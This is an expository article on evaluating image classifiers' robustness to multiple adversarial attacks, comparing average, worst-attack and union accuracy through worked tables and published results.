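# Worst case, average or area under the curve: summarising robustness to several attacks

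## Threat models, robust accuracy and the table of results

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give a wrong answer, and researchers have proposed many defences, which are models built or trained to withstand such changes. Testing a defence properly takes several attacks, and the results form a table of its accuracy against each one. Ranking two defences requires reducing each table to a single number, usually the average accuracy over the attacks, the accuracy against the worst attack for each input, or the area under a curve of accuracy against attack strength. The ranking can depend on which number is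 used.

### Adversarial examples and what the adversary may do

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system produce an error. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the kind of error depends on the adversary. Some adversaries accept any wrong class, while others want a particular one. For example, the writer of a malicious program wants the detector to classify it as harmless, and gains nothing when the detector flags a harmless program.

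Testing robustness is only meaningful if there is some limit on what the adversary can do. An adversary who may swap a photograph of a cat for a photograph of a dog will always change the classifier's answer, and the classifier would be right to change it. The threat model sets the limit. Carlini and colleagues use the term broadly, for assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and they recommend assuming that the adversary knows everything about how the defence works. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use it more narrowly, for the set of changes to an input that the adversary is assumed able to make. The narrower sense is the one that matters for a table of results. An attack is a procedure that searches that set for a change that makes the model fail. One threat model can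 have many attacks, some better than others.

The budget is the limit on the adversary. For images, it is normally the maximum size of the change, written ε. It can also be the maximum number of attempts, as in tests of language models, so readers may need to check which one a paper uses.

### Measuring the size of a change

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers, here scaled to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). Call the change to the list δ, with one entry for each number. The usual ways of measuring its size are the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances:

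$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_j|\delta_j|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_j\delta_j^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|.$$

If an "image" of four numbers changes from (0.50, 0.20, 0.70, 0.10) to (0.53, 0.16, 0.70, 0.10), then δ is (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0). Its ℓ1 size is 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07, its ℓ2 size is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and its ℓ∞ size is 0.04, the largest single change. With ε = 0.05, the adversary may make this change under ℓ2 or ℓ∞ but not under ℓ1.

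The difference becomes large in real images. The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists the customary budgets for CIFAR-10 as 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 (about 0.03) for ℓ∞. Changing every number by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget, but the change has an ℓ2 size of about 1.7 and an ℓ1 size of about 96, far over the other two limits. Changing twelve numbers from 0 to 1 uses exactly the ℓ1 budget but exceeds the other two. The ℓ∞ budget therefore allows faint noise everywhere, while the ℓ1 budget allows drastic changes in a few places. None of the three sets of allowed changes contains another at these budgets, so a model that withstands every change in one set may still fail on changes in another.

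Some threats do not fit a pixel-by-pixel distance. A photograph shifted three pixels to the left looks the same to a person, though nearly every pixel value may have changed. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, test shifts of up to three pixels combined with rotations of up to 30 degrees. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, add elastic deformations, which warp the image, and a JPEG attack, which alters the coefficients used in JPEG compression. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, also include colour changes.

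Each of these has its own ε in its own unit, and the units can't be converted into one another. For elastic deformation, ε limits how far pixels move, while for ℓ∞ it limits how much their values change. Kang and colleagues suggest choosing a range of ε for each attack. At the bottom of the range, a model trained against the attack should be about as accurate as one trained on clean images, and at the top the attack should severely reduce accuracy. When they deliberately chose unbalanced ranges as a test, the ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than in the full results. A comparison across attacks therefore depends on the choice of budgets, even before the results are summarised.

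Carlini and colleagues concede that distance-based threat models are "highly limited" as descriptions of real adversaries. They defend their use on the grounds that a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too, although a model that withstands the small changes may still fail against realistic ones.

### Robust accuracy, and why a measurement is only an upper bound

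Ordinary accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on models with provable robustness, defines the robust accuracy of a classifier f at budget ε as

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f,\varepsilon)=\mathbb{P}\{f(X)=Y \text{ and } f \text{ is } \varepsilon\text{-robust at } X\},$$

where X is an input, Y its correct class, and "ε-robust at X" means that no change of size ε or less alters the model's answer. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy.

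It is hard to check that no permitted change makes the model misclassify an input, because there are far too many changes to try them all, and drawing a few hundred at random gives little idea of the worst one. Researchers instead run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Published tables report the result as robust accuracy, which is always relative to a particular attack at a particular budget.

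For a given set of test inputs, the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. A successful attack produces an altered image that anyone can feed to the model to confirm the error, but a harmful change may still exist when an attack fails to find one.

Measured robust accuracy can depend heavily on the attack used. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has since become the standard test, and ran it on 49 models from published defence papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one model. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of the models and 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under one of the four attacks and 0% under another at the same perturbation budget.

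Croce and Hein show one way that a failed attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Many attacks follow a gradient, the direction of change in the input that most increases the model's loss (a measure of how wrong it is). If the model assigns a probability of almost exactly 1 to the correct class, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein divided the output scores of such a model by a constant. This left its decisions unchanged but made the gradients nonzero again, and the same attack began to succeed.

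AutoAttack does not reach the true value either. Scionis and colleagues assembled larger ensembles of attacks and ran them on 30 models with increasing compute limits. For one ImageNet model, AutoAttack measured 20.3% robust accuracy under ℓ2, while the new ensemble measured 16.8% at its smallest compute limit and 15.5% at its largest. Under ℓ∞, however, AutoAttack was often still slightly stronger. More search within the same ensemble can only lower the estimate, but we cannot tell from attacks alone how far it would fall.

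A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proof. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no permitted change to a given input can alter the model's answer, and the share of inputs for which it succeeds is the certified accuracy. A fast verifier may fail to prove robustness that exists, so certified accuracy can underestimate robustness, whereas attacks can overestimate it. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on handwritten digits in which the upper bound was 48% and a combination of two verifiers certified 36%, so the true figure lies between the two. Most comparisons of defences against several attacks include no certified lower bound, and their results are best read as upper bounds.

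### Adversarial training, and what it leaves open

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to withstand them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form, as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

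Here θ is the model's parameters, L is the loss and S is the threat model. The inner maximisation is an attack that finds, for each training image, the permitted change that raises the loss most. Mądry and colleagues do this by taking repeated small steps along the gradient and, whenever a step leaves S, moving back to the nearest point inside it. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the resulting images. The cycle then repeats with new attacks on the updated model.

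The formula covers only changes within S, and a model that resists those may not resist others. Scionis and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, at the budgets given above. A model trained against ℓ∞ kept 51.5% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, 58.6% under ℓ2 and 4.7% under ℓ1. A model trained against ℓ1 kept 51.7% under ℓ1, 62.2% under ℓ2 and only 35.7% under ℓ∞. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports the same weakness in the four models whose profiles it plots, where ℓ1 attacks did the most damage to those trained on ℓ∞.

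Tramèr and Boneh show how such a conflict can arise with an artificial task. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which usually matches the correct class, and many weak features, each very slightly correlated with it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is safe from small ℓ∞ noise, which can't change any one feature by much, but an ℓ1 adversary can use its whole budget to flip that feature. If a classifier instead adds up the weak features, changing a few of them hardly affects the sum, but ℓ∞ noise can shift all of them at once and reverse it. For suitable budgets, Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier on this task can have an average error over the two threats below one half, the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

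They claim only that the conflict may be common, not that photographs behave like this. Experiments suggest that it extends beyond attacks defined by distances. Tramèr and Boneh found that a CIFAR-10 model trained on rotations and shifts had 0% accuracy under ℓ∞ noise. Kang and colleagues found that training against strong elastic deformations generally raised accuracy on strong elastic attacks and lowered it on every other type they tried. A single robust accuracy, however carefully measured, can therefore miss a model's worst weakness, so researchers test against several attacks.

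### The results table

Suppose a tester has n inputs and m attacks. The results table has a row for each input i and a column for each attack a. Write

$$z_{i,a}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the model still classifies input } i \text{ correctly under attack } a,\\ 0 & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

An input that the model gets wrong without an attack has 0 in every column. The robust accuracy under attack a is the mean of column a, $R_a=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_{i,a}$. Each column's label needs to give the threat model, the attack and the budget. Dai and colleagues use nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, so they have 180 columns for every model.

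A 0 is final, but because attacks can miss adversarial examples, a better search within the same threat model may turn a 1 into a 0.

Robust accuracy can also differ between columns either because some attacks are weaker than others or because the threat models differ. The four attacks in AutoAttack all search the same threat model, so a difference between their columns shows only that some attacks missed adversarial examples that others found. Columns for ℓ1, ℓ∞ and rotations cover different threat models, and a difference between them shows that the model is more robust to some kinds of perturbation than to others.

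Column means leave out which inputs failed. One of Croce and Hein's models kept 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44% accuracy under the four attacks taken singly. Only 18.50% of the inputs withstood all four, fewer than the strongest attack left standing by itself, because some inputs that survived it fell to another. The effect can be much larger. In this invented example two defences, A and B, each face the same five inputs and three attacks:

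| Input i | A: ℓ1 | A: ℓ2 | A: ℓ∞ | B: ℓ1 | B: ℓ2 | B: ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Defence A has a robust accuracy of 80% under each of three attacks, and defence B has 60%. But an adversary who can try all three attacks on each input defeats A on 60% of inputs and B on 40%. Both readings of the table are correct, so we have to decide which single number should rank the defences.

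## Three ways to turn the table into one number

### The definitions

Average accuracy, worst-attack accuracy and union accuracy all come from the same results table, which has entries $z_{i,a}$ for n inputs and m attacks, and column accuracies $R_a$.

Average accuracy is the mean of the m column accuracies:

$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_a R_a.$$

Worst-attack accuracy is the lowest of them:

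$$\text{worst-attack}=\min_a R_a=\min_a\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_{i,a}.$$

Union accuracy is the share of inputs that withstand every attack. The smallest entry in row i is 1 if the input withstands all m attacks and 0 if it fails under any of them, so

$$\text{union}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\ \min_a z_{i,a}.$$

The name refers to the union of the failures. Each attack fools the model on some set of inputs, and the model counts as failing on every input in at least one of those sets.

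The last two formulas apply the same operations in the opposite order. Worst-attack accuracy averages over the inputs and then takes the lowest result across attacks, so the same attack applies to the whole test set. Union accuracy uses the most damaging attack for each input and then averages. In the five-input example above, defence A scores 80% on average and worst-attack accuracy but 40% on union accuracy, while defence B scores 60% on all three.

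### Order and bounds

In any results table, union accuracy is at most worst-attack accuracy, which is at most average accuracy. The first inequality holds because union accuracy is the share of inputs that withstand every attack, and all of those inputs withstand the attack with the lowest accuracy. The second holds because the smallest of several numbers can't exceed their mean.

Union accuracy also has a lower bound. Attack a defeats a share $1-R_a$ of the inputs. Together the attacks defeat the most inputs when no input falls to two of them, and the total is then the sum of the separate shares. Hence

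$$\max\Big(0,\ 1-\sum_a(1-R_a)\Big)\ \le\ \text{union}\ \le\ \min_a R_a.$$

For given per-attack accuracies, union accuracy is highest when every input misclassified under any attack is also misclassified under the strongest one, and lowest when the failures overlap as little as possible. The per-attack accuracies therefore do not determine union accuracy, which also depends on this overlap.

The gap between the bounds widens quickly as the number of attacks grows. If two attacks each leave 90% accuracy, union accuracy is between 80% and 90%. With nine such attacks, it can be from 10% to 90%. With 180 attacks, the number in the benchmark by Dai and colleagues, the lower bound is zero unless the average accuracy exceeds 99.4%.

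Knowing the ordinary accuracy $c$ narrows the range somewhat. If the model gets an input wrong even without an attack, the sum above counts that input $m$ times, once for each column. Attack $a$ defeats only a further share $c-R_a$ of the inputs, so union accuracy is at least $c-\sum_a(c-R_a)$.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports a CIFAR-10 model with 81.1% ordinary accuracy. Its accuracy was 48.0% under ℓ∞ attacks, 64.3% under ℓ2 and 53.0% under ℓ1. These figures alone are consistent with a union accuracy anywhere from about 3% to 48%. The measured value was 47.0%, so nearly every image misclassified under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack was also misclassified under an ℓ∞ attack.

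Only someone with the rows of the table can compute that last figure. Maini and colleagues wanted to compare their models with two older ones by Schott and colleagues, but had only the published accuracy under each type of attack. They entered each older model's lowest accuracy, 39% for one and 8% for the other, in the row for all attacks together, and noted that the true figure might be lower.

### Three defences with the same average

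P, Q and R are invented defences, each tested on the same ten inputs against the same three attacks. The table below lists the inputs on which each defence fails.

| Defence | Fails under attack 1 | Fails under attack 2 | Fails under attack 3 | Average | Worst-attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Q | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 | 70% | 70% | 10% |
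| R | 1 | 1 | 1 to 7 | 70% | 30% | 30% |

P and Q both have 70% accuracy under every attack, so any summary of the column accuracies gives them the same score. Against an adversary with all three attacks, P's accuracy is 70% and Q's is 10%, the highest and lowest values that the bounds allow. P fails on the same three inputs under every attack, so a second or third attack doesn't help the adversary. Q fails on a different three inputs under each attack, so an adversary with all three can defeat it on every input except input 10.

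R has accuracies of 90%, 90% and 30% under the three attacks. The input it misclassifies under the first two is among those it misclassifies under the third, so its union accuracy equals its worst-attack accuracy, 30%.

All three defences have the same average accuracy. Q beats R on worst-attack accuracy, 70% to 30%, but R beats Q on union accuracy, 30% to 10%. An adversary who must use the same attack on every input should therefore prefer to face R, while one who can switch attacks between inputs should prefer Q.

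### Who sets the weights

All three summaries are weighted averages of the entries in the table. Let $w_{i,a}$ be the weight on attack a for input i, with no negative weights and a total of 1 in each row. The score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_a w_{i,a}\,z_{i,a}.$$

For average accuracy, the tester fixes every weight at 1/m before seeing any results. For worst-attack accuracy, the adversary sets the weights after seeing the results but has to use the same ones in every row. The adversary does the most damage by putting all the weight on the column with the lowest accuracy, since a weighted mean of the column accuracies is never below the smallest of them. For union accuracy, the adversary sets the weights separately in each row and puts all the weight on a 0 if the row contains one.

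The scores cannot rise from average to worst-attack to union, because the adversary has more freedom at each step. Letting it choose the attack separately for each input lowers Q's score by 60 percentage points but leaves P's and R's unchanged.

The fixed weights in an average do not have to be equal. Dai and colleagues define an expected error for a defender who knows how often the attacker uses each attack, and they use those frequencies as the weights. P and Q score 70% whatever the frequencies are, because they score 70% against every attack. If the third attack has weight w, R scores 90 − 60w per cent. R therefore ties with P and Q when the weights are equal (w = 1/3), beats them when the attacker uses the third attack less often than that, and loses to them when the attacker uses it more often.

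If every column gets equal weight, the average also depends on which attacks the tester included. In a table with three ℓ∞ attacks and one ℓ1 attack, ℓ∞ gets three quarters of the weight, even if the tester didn't intend that.

### Several attacks on one threat model

If the attacks in every column search the same threat model at the same budget, there is one quantity to estimate, the model's true robust accuracy. A harmful change counts no matter which attack found it, so union accuracy is the lowest upper bound that the results support.

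Average accuracy has no comparable meaning. In Croce and Hein's tests, one model kept 89.48% accuracy under one attack and 0% under another. Its average over all four attacks is 31.3%, although its robust accuracy on the same images is 0%.

AutoAttack reports union accuracy, counting an input as broken if any of its four attacks finds an adversarial example. Croce and Hein combine different kinds of attack because an attack that works well on most models may fail badly on a particular one, and because two attacks with similar accuracies may succeed on different inputs.

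In their results, the first reason mattered much more than the second. For 41 of the 46 models in their main table, union accuracy was less than one percentage point below worst-attack accuracy. The largest gap was 2.17 points, for a model with 29.10% accuracy under the strongest single attack and 26.93% under all four. But the strongest attack was not the same for every model, so a tester who ran only one of the four could still have greatly overestimated a model's robustness.

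The gap can also matter more when few inputs survive. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers that assign a handwritten digit to the class of the most similar stored prototype, in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*. Four ℓ∞ attacks left one of these models with 43%, 21%, 9% and 9% accuracy. Taking the worst attack for each digit lowered accuracy to 5%, roughly half the accuracy under either of the two strongest attacks.

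Carlini and colleagues had already recommended choosing the worst attack for each input. They call this strictly more useful than reporting each attack separately, though they concede that the worst single attack often gives nearly the same figure. Their main argument is that one union accuracy per defence gives a definite order, whereas separate results may lead testers to conclude that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y. That conclusion is of little use, especially if X is strong and Y is weak.

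Keeping the results for each input also helps to detect faulty attacks. Attacks that follow the model's gradient have more information than attacks that only observe its outputs, so they should rarely fail on an input where the latter succeed. Carlini and colleagues suggest looking for inputs where they do fail. If there are many, the defence is probably hiding its gradient from the attack. The average for each attack could look normal even with many such inputs.

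#### Defences with random behaviour

Some defences add randomness, so the same altered image may fool the model on one run and not on the next. The entries in the table are then fractions between 0 and 1. The three definitions, the ordering and the bounds still apply.

For these defences, Croce and Hein average each attack's outcome over five runs and then, for each input, use the attack that succeeded most often. Suppose an input withstands one attack only in runs 1 to 3 and another only in runs 4 and 5. It scores 3/5 against the first and 2/5 against the second, so the rule gives it 2/5. If the tester instead counted a failure whenever either attack succeeded in a given run, the input would score 0, which is its score against an adversary who knows each random draw in advance.

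One randomised defence had 30.1% accuracy under one attack and 31.9% under another, but 26.3% when Croce and Hein counted the more damaging attack for each input. The 3.8-point gap between 30.1% and 26.3% is larger than any in their main table. Some of it may be chance, because the lower of two noisy averages tends to fall below the true value.

### Several threat models

The columns of a table may instead cover different threat models, such as ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Maini and colleagues treat these as one larger threat model. If $\Delta_p$ is the set of changes within the budget for distance p, the adversary may use any change in

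$$\Delta_{\mathcal S}=\bigcup_{p\in\mathcal S}\Delta_p,$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of distances. A model withstands this adversary on an input only if it withstands every change in every one of the sets. Union accuracy over all the columns is then an upper bound on robust accuracy for the combined threat model.

The adversary in this definition can make an ℓ1 change or an ℓ∞ change to an image, but not both. A test that applies several kinds of change in sequence measures robustness to their combination, which a model could lack even if it withstands each change separately. Dai and colleagues describe one such benchmark, CARBEN, which optimises the order in which it applies ℓ∞ noise, rotation and changes of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast.

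The union over threat models is the same whether the tester takes the minimum over all the columns at once or first within each threat model and then across them. Maini and colleagues report the worst case for each image at both levels. An average, however, depends on the grouping. If the tester combines the attacks within each threat model before averaging, extra ℓ∞ attacks no longer give ℓ∞ extra weight.

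The next table compares the three summaries on published results. The average is the plain mean of the accuracies in the second column.

| Model | Separate accuracies | Average | Worst-attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, four ℓ∞ attacks (Croce and Hein) | 61.74, 59.54, 60.12, 66.63 | 62.0% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10, four ℓ∞ attacks (Croce and Hein) | 69.62, 29.73, 29.10, 66.77 | 48.8% | 29.1% | 26.9% |
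| Digits, four ℓ∞ attacks (Saralajew and colleagues) | 43, 21, 9, 9 | 20.5% | 9% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 (Maini and colleagues) | 48.0, 64.3, 53.0 | 55.1% | 48.0% | 47.0% |
| Digits, ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 (Maini and colleagues) | 51.0, 61.9, 52.6 | 55.2% | 51.0% | 42.1% |

For 8.9% of the digits, the ℓ∞ attacks failed against the last model but an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack succeeded. This is about four times the largest gap in Croce and Hein's main table. Attacks on the same threat model exploit the same weakness, so if they work properly, they should succeed on mostly the same inputs. There is less reason to expect this overlap between threat models, although the CIFAR-10 model shows that it can occur.

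Carlini and colleagues say their advice applies only when both defences face the same threat model. They consider it meaningless to compare a defence against ℓ∞ changes with one against ℓ0 changes, where ℓ0 is the number of entries that change. Saralajew and colleagues' results show why. Their prototype model, the one in the table above, kept 79% accuracy under ℓ0 attacks and 5% under ℓ∞. A model by Mądry and colleagues, trained against ℓ∞, kept 1% under ℓ0 and 93% under ℓ∞. The 79% and 93% were measured against different adversaries, so ranking the models by them would be a mistake. Saralajew and colleagues give a separate worst case for each distance.

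Combining the threat models formally meets the condition, since both defences then face the same set of changes, but it may not fairly test what each defence was for. In this example, the union accuracy over the two distances is at most 5% for one model and at most 1% for the other. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model can be useful research but does not break the defence, which never claimed to resist it. They recommend broader tests for defences that claim general robustness.

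The objection is much weaker for the methods that Maini and colleagues compare, because these are all designed to resist attacks under all three distances together. They argue that trade-offs between separate threat models are hard to compare, whereas accuracy against the union is a single measure that all the methods are meant to improve.

### The same names for different numbers

Authors do not use these terms consistently. The following table gives the labels in six papers.

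| Paper | Label | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | worst case | union accuracy within one threat model |
| Saralajew and colleagues | worst-case | union accuracy, separately for each distance |
| Maini and colleagues | all attacks | union accuracy over three threat models |
| *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) | worst-case accuracy | worst-attack accuracy |
| Dai and colleagues | worst-case competitiveness ratio | lowest relative accuracy under any attack |
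| Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++* | union | average accuracy |

"Worst case" is the most ambiguous label, since it can refer to the worst attack for each input or for the whole test set. *Robust Federated Inference*, which studies ways to combine several models' predictions when an adversary may interfere with some of them, defines its term as the minimum accuracy across attacks. *Auto-ART* reports that, for ten image classifiers, the average over several distances was 11.2 points above the worst case. Union accuracy can't exceed worst-attack accuracy, so under either reading it is at least 11.2 points below the average.

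The worst-case score of Dai and colleagues differs from union accuracy in two ways. They divide the model's accuracy under each attack by the accuracy of a model trained specifically against that attack, and then take the smallest ratio:

$$100\times\min_a\frac{R_a}{R_a^{*}},$$

where $R_a^{*}$ is the accuracy of the specialised model. The minimum is over attacks, so one attack applies to the whole test set. The division can also change which attack counts as the worst. If a model has 40% accuracy where the specialised model has 50%, and 60% where the specialised model has 90%, the first attack leaves the lower accuracy but the second gives the lower ratio. Dai and colleagues divide because an attack that even a specialised model can't withstand would otherwise dominate every score. They do use a true union in one place: for a distance based on how similar two images look to a neural network,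 they run two attacks and count an image as lost if either succeeds.

The label in *Generalist++* is more misleading. The paper proposes training separate copies of a model for different tasks and merging them, and it tests the result with AutoAttack under ℓ∞ and ℓ2. Wang and colleagues define "union robustness" as the average of the two accuracies. For ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with the smaller of their two networks, they report 44.37% under ℓ∞, 56.99% under ℓ2 and a "union" of 50.68%. The last figure can't be a union accuracy, because it is higher than the ℓ∞ accuracy. Given the network's ordinary accuracy of 84.32%, the true union accuracy is between 17.0% and 44.4%. Readers can check a reported union accuracy in the same way whenever a paper also gives the separate accuracies.

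Labelling the average as "union" accuracy affects the paper's conclusions. On the same network, the version of Wang and colleagues' method trained on both distances has 46.24% accuracy under ℓ∞ and 65.09% under ℓ2, and its "union" of 55.67% is the highest in the table. One competing method has 48.32% and 55.57%, which gives a lower "union" of 51.95% but a higher worst-attack accuracy. True union accuracy could be anywhere from 24.4% to 46.2% for Wang and colleagues' method and from 21.9% to 48.3% for the competitor, so the published figures do not show which is better against an adversary who can choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 for each image.

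## What the average and the worst case per input reward

A tester decides which attacks to run, how strong to make them and how much effort to put into each. These decisions affect average accuracy and union accuracy differently, and can change which of two defences scores higher.

An invented defence, S, has 60% accuracy under each of three attacks, while another, T, has 80%, 80% and 10%. In this example, any input that falls to one attack also falls to every stronger one, so union accuracy equals the lowest of the separate accuracies. The table shows what happens when the tester adds attacks.

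| Attacks | S: average | T: average | S: union | T: union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | 60% | 56.7% | 60% | 10% |
| With one variant of attack 1 | 60% | 62.5% | 60% | 10% |
| With two variants of attack 1 | 60% | 66% | 60% | 10% |
| With two variants of attack 3 | 60% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| With an attack that no defence withstands | 45% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |

### Near-duplicate attacks

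A variant here is an attack that breaks the same inputs as the original. S leads T on both summaries at first, but adding one variant of attack 1 puts T ahead on the average. Adding two variants of attack 3 lowers T's average to 38%. The tester can therefore move T's average by 28 points without learning anything new about T. Union accuracy stays the same because a variant breaks only inputs that the original already breaks, so it doesn't change the lowest entry in any row.

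Testers can easily include near-duplicate attacks by accident. Carlini and colleagues give the example of the Basic Iterative Method and Projected Gradient Descent, two widely used attacks that are nearly identical except that the second starts from a random point. They advise testers to run only one of them and spend the remaining effort on a different kind of attack. If testers run both, the second attack may break a few extra inputs, which rightly lowers union accuracy slightly.

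With several threat models, it is less clear what counts as a duplicate. The nine attack types in the benchmark by Dai and colleagues include two JPEG attacks and two that shift pixels. The benchmark's average gives every type equal weight, so each of these pairs counts about twice as much as ℓ∞ noise. Treating the two JPEG attacks as one kind of threat would give a different average from the same results.

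Testers can instead set the weights openly. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests CIFAR-10 models on 21 attacks. It gives the three distance-based attacks a weight of 6 each and the other 18 a weight of 1 each, so the two groups count equally. The paper proposes CAS, a method that trains on one attack at a time and favours those with the largest estimated benefit. An older method, PCGrad, combines the gradients from all the attacks at every step. CAS averages 52.9% on the distance-based attacks and 50.7% on the rest, while PCGrad averages 53.8% and 50.4%. With the published weights, PCGrad leads by 52.1% to 51.8%. If every attack had the same weight, CAS would lead by 51.0% to 50.8%. The choice of weights alone therefore decides which method ranks first, although both gaps are too small to matter, given that the standard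 deviation between training runs is up to 0.35 points.

### Attacks that no defence withstands

The last row of the table adds an attack that leaves both defences with no correct answers. Union accuracy is then zero for both, so it can't rank them. S still has the higher average, because both averages fall by a quarter. Adding any attack on which all defences have the same accuracy keeps the order of the averages and narrows the gaps between them.

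Some budgets make high accuracy impossible. As Carlini and colleagues point out, an ℓ∞ change of 0.5 can turn any image into a solid grey one. A classifier has to give all these grey images the same answer, so with ten equally common classes it is right at most 10% of the time. Including this budget therefore caps every defence's union accuracy at 10%.

The ratios that Dai and colleagues use to avoid this problem work less well when the specialised model's accuracy is close to zero. If the specialised model has 1% accuracy and the tested model has 2%, the score is 200, though the difference may be only a few images.

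Worst-case scores can also be near zero when it is possible to defend against the attacks. The best average score among the 16 models in that benchmark is 67.76 out of 100, but the highest worst-case score is only 3.30. Under at least one attack, even the model with that worst-case score has only about a thirtieth of the accuracy that a specialised model achieves under the same attack, so an impossible budget can't explain the low score. Elastic deformation was the hardest attack type for these models, and none averaged more than 38.48 on it.

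*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) reports union accuracy and the "unseen mean", which is the average accuracy over the kinds of attack that the model did not train on. The paper uses this mean to measure how well robustness carries over to other threats. Its own method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), trains on changes that are small according to a neural network's measure of how similar two images look. The table gives some of the paper's results on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

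| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Union, five attacks | Unseen mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Small pixel shifts | 77.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| JPEG attack | 84.8% | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 0.5% | 11.3% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 31.5% |
| PAT | 72.6% | 32.5% | 46.4% |

The first four models are within 0.6 points of each other on union accuracy, but their unseen means range from 0.1% to 11.3%. The average is more likely to show whether a change to the training method had any effect on a weak model.

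Another reason to distrust a ranking by union accuracy this close to zero is that a classifier that gives every image the same answer can score higher. No attack can change its answer, so with 100 equally common classes it has 1% union accuracy, more than any of the first four models in the table. Its ordinary accuracy is also 1%, so reporting ordinary accuracy exposes the problem. Dai and colleagues observed something similar during ℓ∞ adversarial training on CIFAR-10. An untrained model performs at chance level, so it keeps about 10% accuracy even under the worst attack. In the first 50 rounds of training, the model's worst-case score fell quickly while its average score generally rose.

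### Attacks that fail because of a mistake

The examples so far assume that each attack works properly. Suppose a defence's true accuracies against three attacks are 60%, 60% and 20%, again with nested failures, but the tester runs one attack badly and measures 90% accuracy against it.

| Measurement | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks run well | 60% | 60% | 20% | 46.7% | 20% |
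| Attack 3 run badly | 60% | 60% | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Attack 1 run badly | 90% | 60% | 20% | 56.7% | 20% |

When attack 3 goes wrong, the average is 23 points too high and union accuracy is 40 points too high, which is the share of inputs that only attack 3 would have broken. When attack 1 goes wrong, the average is 10 points too high, but union accuracy is correct because attacks 2 and 3 break the same inputs. Union accuracy is therefore unaffected by mistakes in redundant attacks, but it can be badly wrong when the faulty attack is the only one that would have broken many of the inputs.

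Suppose the tester also runs a fourth attack that searches the same threat model as attack 3 and leaves 25% accuracy. If attack 3 goes wrong, measured union accuracy is still at most 25%, close to the true 20%, but the average over the four attacks is 58.8% when it should be 41.3%. Overlapping attacks therefore make union accuracy less sensitive to a failed attack, although they distort the weights in an average.

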